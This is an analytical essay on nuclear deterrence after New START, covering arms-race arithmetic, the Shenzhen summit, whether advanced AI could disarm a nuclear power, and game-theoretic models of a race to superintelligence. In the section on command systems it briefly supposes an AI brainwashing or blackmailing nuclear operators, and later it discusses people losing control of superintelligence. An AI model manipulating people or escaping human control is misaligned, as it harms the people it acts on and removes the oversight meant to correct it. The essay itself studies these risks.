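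Whether 192 tubes are enough depends on what the United States wants them to achieve. It might want at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wants at least as many as the United States and China combined. If *A*, *R* and *C* are the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads, these goals require *A* ≥ *R* + *C* and *R* ≥ *A* + *C*. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2*C*, so both countries can meet their goals only if China has no warheads. Otherwise, at least one of them would always fall short, and they would never stop building.

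Survivable retaliation does not have this problem, because all three countries can have it at once. The DF-61 may be less alarming than it looks, because a mobile missile is harder to destroy in a first strike. But American planners who still want to limit damage will see it as another target that is difficult to destroy.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Diplomacy has so far added little. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and last met with China on nuclear arms control in November 2023. In August 2026 a source told the Moscow newspaper Kommersant that Russia and the United States had no dialogue. In late September Peskov said that talks on a new treaty should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

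On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also set no timetable and that Putin acknowledged compliance would be voluntary.

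Russian officials gave different impressions of what would follow. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the next day that there were no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant. Five days later, Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the summit's subjects and might return to nuclear risks, Life.ru reported. A Russian military analyst quoted by the state outlet Sputnik thought Moscow was ready to negotiate a new treaty with mutual inspections (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Blinova, 2026).

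Xi's published statement did not repeat that China would refuse arms control until the United States and Russia had made deep cuts, and this omission may be the most interesting change. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He also said that a country needs only "about ten", but that deep cuts would be hard for him.

### Ten months without limits

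The end of the treaty did not start an immediate rush to deploy more weapons. The best evidence is that neither country seems to have rushed to load weapons at its bomber bases, where either could have loaded hundreds within weeks. We can infer much less from the slower options. If the United States had decided in February to add warheads to its submarine missiles, the work might still be unfinished in December.

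Besides deterrence, the two countries may be showing restraint partly because they cannot easily build more weapons. Both designed their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that the treaty's limits would continue, and the American programme is short of money, staff and time.

Fifty years of negotiated limits also gave the two countries arsenals of similar size and a good knowledge of each other's forces. They had neither in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was far behind and kept building. The months since February are therefore evidence only that restraint may briefly outlast the treaties that shaped it, not that it would have developed without them or will survive the growth of China's arsenal, which no treaty has ever limited.

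Putin's offer covered one year, ending on 5 February 2027. Lavrov's version has no end date but lapses as soon as the United States exceeds the old limits.

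## Whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power

The end of New START has mattered less than it might have because American and Russian leaders both still expect enough of their weapons to survive an attack to be able to retaliate. Advanced AI could undermine that expectation. In the basic model, the question is whether a lead in AI could raise *s*, the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, enough that the threat of retaliation no longer deters the leading state.

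*V*, the prize for getting ahead in AI, is also smaller if AI cannot disarm a nuclear power. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that if deterrence holds, a nuclear power that loses the AI race loses the ability to police the globe but can still defend its own territory. Wealth alone can achieve little against nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace point out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

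Some people expect advanced AI to be able to disarm a nuclear power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, according to Goldstein and Salib. More generally, a state could escape retaliation by destroying the rival's weapons, blocking the order to fire them or shooting down the missiles.

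### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile silos do not move, and accurate warheads already threaten them. AI would make the most difference against weapons that survive by hiding.

To find submarines, an advanced AI would have to pick out very faint signals across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. It could combine sonar, magnetic sensors to detect steel hulls, and satellite radar to look for wakes. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests adding satellite lasers, which could detect submarines up to 200 metres deep in clear weather. Satellites would reveal a submarine's position only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow it between sightings.

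The drones may be the weakest part of this plan. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the drones have little room for power and equipment, and that sending signals through seawater is difficult. Tracking submarines continuously would therefore take better batteries and electronics as well as better AI. The submarines' owner could also jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep the real submarines under guard near home. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

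AI could help an attacker find mobile missiles, but a launcher can move before a warhead arrives. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images than their analysts can examine. An AI system could search them, and photographs of launchers on parade in Beijing could help train it to recognise its targets. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour for the 15 minutes between the last sighting and the explosion. It could then be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If one warhead can wreck a launcher anywhere within an area of 30 square kilometres, the attacker needs about 11 warheads to be sure of destroying it, or about 42 if it drives at 80 kilometres an hour. These figures are illustrative, and a launcher that has to stay on roads has fewer places to go. AI could also help by shortening the delay, since halving the time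 cuts the area to a quarter.

The owner can also hide launchers in tunnels or under netting, build decoys and, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these measures are cheap and do not require AI as good as the attacker's. However, the traditional practice of moving launchers at night or under cloud is becoming less useful because radar satellites can image the ground in both conditions.

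### Disabling command systems

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. AI would have to break into some of the world's best-protected networks, block every route the order could take, and keep its access secret until the attack. The American command system has more than 150 parts, according to Lalwani. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

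Cyberattacks are the hardest threat to judge, because AI is already good at finding flaws in software and nobody outside a few governments knows what flaws these networks have. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright but might confuse or delay it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, suggests that a delay of minutes or hours could give the attacker time to hunt down the remaining weapons. Fearon replies that the interruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered.

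Governments can make such an attack harder by cutting these networks off from all others and by using random, single-use codes printed on paper, which do not depend on a mathematical problem that a better computer might solve. Some forces can also retaliate without a new order. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

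Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the nuclear system, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively predicts that leaders will have their own AI advisers to protect them from such manipulation.

### Near-perfect missile defence

To stop a large retaliatory attack, a missile defence would have to track hundreds of missiles, tell warheads from decoys and destroy nearly all the warheads, usually in less than 30 minutes. AI could predict the missiles' paths faster and might recognise decoys better. But it would have to learn what the rival's decoys look like, and the rival could spoil the training data by staging misleading tests.

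Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles before they release their decoys, but at any given moment most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that rate, stopping 20 such missiles launched together from one area would take about 32,000. The tens of thousands of interceptors that Pimpale envisages could therefore stop a small salvo, but not most of the Russian or Chinese force.

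Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Fearon suggests that states could smuggle bombs into a rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it is concerned about American missile defences. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

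But a shield could be useful if it only had to stop the warheads that survived its owner's first strike, as with the missile defences of the 1960s. This is the role Pimpale has in mind. Even that would be difficult. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) gives the example of a first strike that destroys 95 per cent of the rival's arsenal. Against China's roughly 600 warheads, that would leave 30. If the shield had a 0.9 chance of stopping each one, at least one would get through about 96 per cent of the time. With a 0.99 chance, at least one would still get through about 26 per cent of the time.

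### An attack nobody can rehearse

Fearon gives a more general reason to doubt all three methods. A disarming strike consists of thousands of steps, and no government can test it against the real target. If 1,000 of the steps are essential and each works with probability 0.999, they all work only 37 per cent of the time. At 0.9999, that rises to 90 per cent. AI could produce better simulations, but nobody could check them against a real attack, so a leader would find it hard to know which figure was right.

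Small chances of missing a weapon add up in the same way. If a country hides 20 weapons independently and AI finds each with probability 0.99, the chance of finding them all is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Even if the attacker destroys every weapon it finds, at least one survives about 18 per cent of the time. The table gives this chance for other numbers.

| Hidden weapons | Each found with probability 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
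|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |

With *V* = 10 and *D* = 100, attacking the 20 weapons at a detection rate of 0.99 is worth 8.2 − 18.2 = −10, so the attacker waits, even though the attack would succeed more than four times in five. The calculation assumes that a single surviving weapon would do as much harm as a full retaliation, which is more plausible for a submarine with dozens of warheads than for one bomb. If *D* were below about 45, the attacker would do better to attack. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute, which better technology cannot settle, over whether a few surviving weapons deter about as well as many. Many academics think they do, while supporters of damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

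The chances of finding each weapon may not be independent either. If the weapons share a weakness, such as the same engine noise, one discovery could expose them all. In the extreme case, the attacker finds all 20 with probability 0.99 and otherwise finds none, so the chance that any survive falls from 18 to 1 per cent. A country may therefore gain more from a second way of hiding its weapons than from hiding more of them in the same way.

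The attacker's failures can also be linked. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a software fault or an undetected deception ruins the whole plan, *s* cannot exceed 0.9, no matter how good the sensors are. That is just below the basic example's threshold of 0.91, but this much doubt would not restrain a state that expects a decisive advantage or fears that its rival will get one.

### Limits on what AI can know

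Some limits may hold for any AI. Fearon cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 paper by the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, which discusses limits set by the laws of physics and by computational complexity (how much calculation a problem requires). In an earlier book, Geist argued that no computer could combine data from different sensors well enough to make a disarming strike possible, and that defenders can use decoys to make the problem as hard as they like.

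Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that complexity theory sets no practical limits on AI, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions and how they behave as problems grow. This is a good objection, since an attacker needs only a good enough answer for one navy on one day, rather than a method that works against every possible navy.

Missing information may limit an attacker's AI more firmly than computing power does. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until even an arbitrarily intelligent AI cannot predict what will happen. Fearon similarly notes that if a general chooses between plans by flipping a coin in private, AI cannot know the result in advance. But moving a launcher at random protects it only if there are gaps in the surveillance, because an attacker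 that can watch it continuously does not have to predict where it will go.

### When weapons research outruns the defender

Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been infeasible mainly because they cost too much, and that AI could change this by automating weapons research. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender cannot afford to keep up as its rival builds more missiles. AI would reverse the rival's advantage if it cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million.

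This example requires a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale expects roughly a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold fall is uncertain. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between about half and 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Some saving there is certainly possible, since the device a satellite uses to work out its orientation can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

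*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* focuses more on speed than on cost. It argues that if the United States had acquired a fully developed long-range missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been sorely tempted to strike. In reality, each improvement came slowly enough for the rival to respond, but AI might compress decades of weapons research into a much shorter time. Nuclear weapons would then give a lagging state some time, but it could not use that time to catch up without its own AI industry. According to the essay, China will probably keep its deterrent because it has such an industry. Russia is more likely to decline economically until it is vulnerable to political collapse, and smaller nuclear powers are more exposed to a disarming strike.

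Building more weapons of the same kind is the weakest of Fearon's replies to this argument. If AI cuts the chance of missing each weapon from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the owner needs 200 weapons instead of 20 to keep an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. Another tenfold improvement would require 2,000. Hiding the weapons in a new way is better because the attacker may have to start its search again, as the US Navy partly did when Soviet submarines moved closer to home. Decoys, netting and better-isolated networks are also fairly quick to introduce, while new submarines take years. Testing the attack remains almost as difficult, because faster research does not let the attacker rehearse on the real target.

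Fearon concedes that time lags could matter for conventional missile forces, and that it would help the defender to have time to adjust. He also says that the speed of nuclear countermeasures depends on political and organisational circumstances. So there could be a dangerous period when a new way of finding weapons works and the rival has not yet responded.

Attackers face delays too, since they have to build, test and learn to use whatever AI designs. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome was three years. A rival would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could respond while they were still going up. But Winter-Levy notes that the rival might not notice if an AI system suddenly got better at analyzing images and signals its owner already collects. This seems the most dangerous kind of progress, because the defender might not know it had anything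 to fix. Mobile launchers are probably more vulnerable to such progress than submarines, which existing sensors seldom detect.

Forecasts of AI progress are a poor basis for assuming that there will be time. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that AI would take about 45 years to do mathematical research, with answers ranging from about 15 to almost 85 years. OpenAI's systems made mathematical discoveries within nine years. Building weapons takes longer than writing proofs, but the research behind the weapons could still be done decades earlier than forecast.

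Greater accuracy might also weaken the moral objection to striking first. Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press's work, suggests that future missiles could destroy silos with very small warheads and little fallout, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

A disarming strike on Russia or China still looks very unlikely to succeed in the next few years, because the attacker would need major advances against several kinds of weapon at once, before the rival responded. It is less certain that small arsenals relying on one or two ways of hiding would survive such a strike.

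### What fear of vulnerability can do

A government that thinks its deterrent is failing may act dangerously even if it is wrong. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the technology can do. Another contributor, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

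Fearon thinks a deliberate attack of this kind is unlikely outside an intense crisis. A frightened government is more likely to make its weapons easier to fire. It could adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. It could also let officers launch without the leader's order. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might do this if it feared that AI-controlled drones could assassinate the president, who alone can order a launch. They also imagine weapons that fire automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals.

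These measures make retaliation more certain but also make accidents more likely. Suppose a country gives 20 commanders the power to launch, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake or without permission. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such launch is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, and it rises with each additional commander.

Horowitz argues that the risks a state takes with AI in its nuclear forces depend largely on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A confident state has little reason to give an unreliable system control over warning or launch. A state that fears losing its weapons within minutes may accept the risk, and Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted. American caution about AI in nuclear systems and Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers fit this argument, but he acknowledges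 that there is very little evidence so far.

AI could also make warning systems safer by recognising a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think and to identify a false alarm. But officers might trust it too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. An officer who had learned to rely on an AI system might not have questioned it. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable information contradicted it.

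Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new technology more than its performance justifies. Accidents may then make them trust it too little, until experience brings their trust into line with its performance. Attackers can also be overconfident if they believe an AI system's report that it has found every enemy launcher.

States are also likely to respond by building larger arsenals, which would be costly and increase distrust. But larger arsenals may be less dangerous than automation. Horowitz suggests that a state with more or better missiles may have less need for risky uses of AI. Schelling similarly argued that a high limit on missiles can be safer than a low one.

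The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions or rules for keeping a "human in the loop". Horowitz proposes a shared commitment to human control over launches, but expects the states least sure of their second-strike capability to be the least willing to join.

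## The race to superintelligence as a contest to move first

Superintelligence could ruin a state even if nobody used it as a weapon. Many researchers worry that people might lose control of a system far more capable than they are, which would harm its developer and everyone else. A nuclear power that holds back can hope that its rival will too, and that neither will suffer. But staying out of an AI race would not protect a state from a disaster its rival causes.

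### When a shared disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on this difference. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it first, and *a* the chance that it is safe. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *f* of the value and the first mover gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*, which here stands for a shared catastrophe instead of retaliation. The expected payoffs are

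first mover: (1 − *f*)*aV* − (1 − *a*)*D* − *I*

follower: *faV* − (1 − *a*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *a*)*D*, is the same for both, so it cancels when a state compares the two. As long as *f* is below one half, moving first is better than following if

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*f*)*a*).

A state that cared only whether deployment was worth the risk would need a much larger prize. The first mover's expected payoff is positive only if

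*V* > (*I* + (1 − *a*)*D*) / ((1 − *f*)*a*).

Suppose *I* = 1, *a* = 0.5, *f* = 0 and *D* = 100. The first threshold is 1/0.5 = 2, and the second is 51/0.5 = 102. If *V* is 50, deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and following is worth −50. Each state therefore tries to deploy first, although it expects a net loss and both would be better off if neither deployed.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region. If *D* doubles to 200, the second threshold rises to 202 but the first stays at 2. Even a state that waited until its own expected payoff was positive would deploy too early for the two states' combined interest. With *D* = 100, they lose 200 in total in a catastrophe, so deployment is worth the risk to the pair only above 202.

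Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives and *a* is the chance that a first strike disarms the rival. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −(1 − *a*)*D*, so the damage no longer cancels out. With the same numbers, a state attacks only if *V* is above 102, and this threshold rises with *D*. Apart from the cost *I*, this is the same calculation as in the basic model of a first strike. A Lowy Institute article similarly argues that deterrence cannot stop an AI race because the winner keeps the prize but shares the risk of extinction with the whole world.

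### What the result depends on

Tan also assumes that when a state waits, its rival waits too in the nuclear case but deploys in the AI case.

Let *q* now be the chance that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Waiting then costs *q*(1 − *a*)*D*, and with *f* = 0 the state does better to deploy only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)*D*) / *a*.

| Chance that the rival deploys, *q* | Value above which a state deploys |
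|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 52 |
| 0 | 102 |

The catastrophe cancels out completely only when the rival is certain to deploy. Even a one-in-ten chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold sixfold. Tan defends the model as describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of the last few weeks before deployment, but it can't settle whether two states could both keep waiting, because it assumes the rival won't wait. Tan also cites earlier work on commercial research races in which both rivals delay, like marathon runners who pace each other before the final sprint.

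A smaller AI disaster could slow the race more than Tan expects. Tan argues that such a "warning shot" would hardly slow it, because it would only persuade governments that *D* is larger. But if each government thinks its rival is as likely to wait as to deploy, raising *D* from 100 to 200 raises the threshold from 52 to 102.

The cancellation also requires both states' AI to be equally safe. Tan considers a state that believes its AI would be safer than its rival's. With *D* = 100, a difference of one percentage point lowers the threshold from 2 to 0, so the state would deploy an AI worth nothing to it to stop the rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one. Tan thinks this belief is common, and notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their haste this way.

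The opposite can also happen. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time *t* according to *a* = 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the speed of learning, so a rival that deploys later deploys a safer system. If *λ* is 0.1 a year, *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in a little over two years. A state that could deploy now, and expects its rival to deploy in two years, would reduce the chance of catastrophe by letting the rival go first. It deploys now only if *V* is above about 22. The risk of a shared disaster therefore gives a hasty state some reason to wait, even when its rival is certain to deploy eventually.

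### One game with two stable outcomes

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result than Tan. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose careful or accelerated development. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, but a careful country facing an accelerating one is first only with probability *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*.

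For an example, let *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| Accelerates | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

When the rival is careful, accelerating gains a country 24 but incurs the shared cost *c*, so restraint is stable if *c* is above 24. In general, the condition is *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The shared cost only has to exceed the part of the first-mover advantage that a country can expect to gain by accelerating, not the whole advantage, which is 80 here.

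If its rival accelerates, a country loses *c* whatever it does and gains 24 by accelerating too. The right-hand column of the table shows this case, in which *c* cancels out as it does in Tan's model. Both models therefore imply that a state should accelerate if its rival is sure to, but Tan leaves out the column in which the rival holds back. If *c* is above 24, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and which occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. At *c* = 40, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is less than 40 per cent likely to accelerate.

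In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this situation a trust dilemma. In one example, they suppose that the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they will build it, because 10 per cent is less than 20. Although these leaders want only to survive the race, they would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint to hold back.

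Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI has a chance *h* of arriving in each one. If one country accelerates, the other can then punish it by accelerating for good. If the pace of development doesn't affect ordinary profits before AGI arrives, restraint in the example is stable when *c* is above 24*h*. When AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, any cost above 2.4 is enough, because a country that accelerates will probably face many rounds in which its rival does too. When the chance is 90 per cent, the cost has to be above 21.6. Mutual restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, because there is less time to punish a breach.

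Punishment also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, since a leading country that sees its rival is years behind can take the time to make its AI safer. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a country that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that cooperation may become possible once a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI to more countries.

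### Pausing out of self-interest

A moratorium usually means an agreement, but a state might also pause because pausing is in its own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when this would happen. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

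In their model, each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*K* to both states. If *W* = 1 and *K* = 2, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −2, so a catastrophe is twice as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

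Racing against a rival who pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by some factor *g*. If success depends closely on who has the greater capability, *g* is about 4.5, so racing alone turns an even chance into 82 per cent. If the technology is less predictable, *g* is only about 2.1. Let *R* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state then pauses alongside a pausing rival if

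*K* ≥ *W*(1 − 1/*g*)*R* / 0.15 − 1,

and it pauses even alongside a racing rival if

*K* ≥ 0.85*W*(*g* − 1)*R* / 0.15 − 1.

These formulas give the following thresholds for *K*, with *W* = 1 and *g* = 4.5 except where the table says otherwise:

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, less predictable technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
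| Equal states, *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Always | 1.0 |
| Follower with a 10% chance | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two equal states will both race if *K* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, as in Abraham and colleagues' model.

A large lead changes this. If *K* is 2, the leader pauses even though the follower races, because the leader will probably win anyway and doesn't want to win with unsafe AI. The follower races because it would otherwise have little chance of winning. Once *K* is above 3.7, both pause without needing to trust each other, whereas equal states would need a *K* of 8.9 to do the same.

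In this model, two equal states that both pause give up little, because each still has an even chance of winning later with a safe system. A permanent ban would be much less attractive because it would remove that chance. The 15 per cent risk is only a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers.

The value of *K* depends on how much worse leaders think catastrophe would be than defeat. Anyone who thinks human extinction is many times worse than defeat has a *K* well above 1.6, but a government that thinks the two are equally bad has a *K* of 0. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

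Roussel and colleagues argue that *K* is rising. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This shows that more people take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence that any government considers that danger much worse than losing to a rival, since a government gives up very little by signing a declaration.

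### Would the lead be decisive?

States have less reason to race if the winner cannot dominate the loser. In Tan's model, a follower that can catch up receives a larger share *f*, although the effect is small until the share is nearly half. With *I* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, a share of 25 per cent raises the racing threshold only from 2 to 4, while 45 per cent raises it to 20. At 50 per cent, a state has no reason to go first. Tan proposes reaching such shares through a treaty, or making the first mover deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed AI without a safety certificate. Neither is self-enforcing, because both would need an authority that could make a superpower keep its commitments. Followers might also catch up without either arrangement.

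Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state with the most advanced AI might easily dominate a rival with today's systems, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. If AI improves in many small steps, a state might need a lead of 15 steps, rather than one, to dominate its rival.

Rivals could also steal the leader's models. On a common five-level security scale, only the highest level is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and thought the companies were very unlikely to be able to reach level four or five within a few months. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which requires only ordinary access to the better model.

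However, a thief gets only the leader's current model, and needs enough chips and expertise to run and improve it. The leader would still have an advantage if it could run many more copies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn an AI lead quickly into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. This argument is good for conquest but weaker for cyberattacks and intelligence analysis, which need no new factories. However, those alone probably could not disarm a large nuclear power.

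The main counterargument is that AI could speed up AI research. Each generation of systems would help to build the next, and progress would accelerate into what researchers call an *intelligence explosion*. A short lead in time could then become a very large lead in capability. Suppose that one state is three months ahead when its AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old rate. The leader therefore has about three months to turn its advantage into power before the rival makes the same jump. If the rival has too few chips to go as fast, the leader has longer.

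Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it harder to keep control, and that a state that cannot control its own AI has no decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that only a sudden leap could be decisive, because gradual progress would let rivals keep up or interfere, and that control would be most difficult during such a leap. These are strong reasons not to want a race, but they may do little to stop one. In Tan's example, if the rival is sure to deploy anyway, lowering the chance of safety from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the racing threshold only from 2 to 10.

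Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in a table of payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On these numbers, though, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their argument therefore also depends on their claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If restraint reduced the chance of a rival racing from 0.9 to 0.3, the expected payoff would be 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for holding back and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 for racing.

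### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The two governments may not be racing at all. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought they were not, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. But they also quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

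The American lead in models that the public can use is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare downloadable models with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December, the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them.

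The gap in computing capacity is much larger. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only one site in each country. Still, a country short of chips might keep up while progress is steady, then fall behind quickly if AI starts doing most of the research, because it could run fewer AI researchers.

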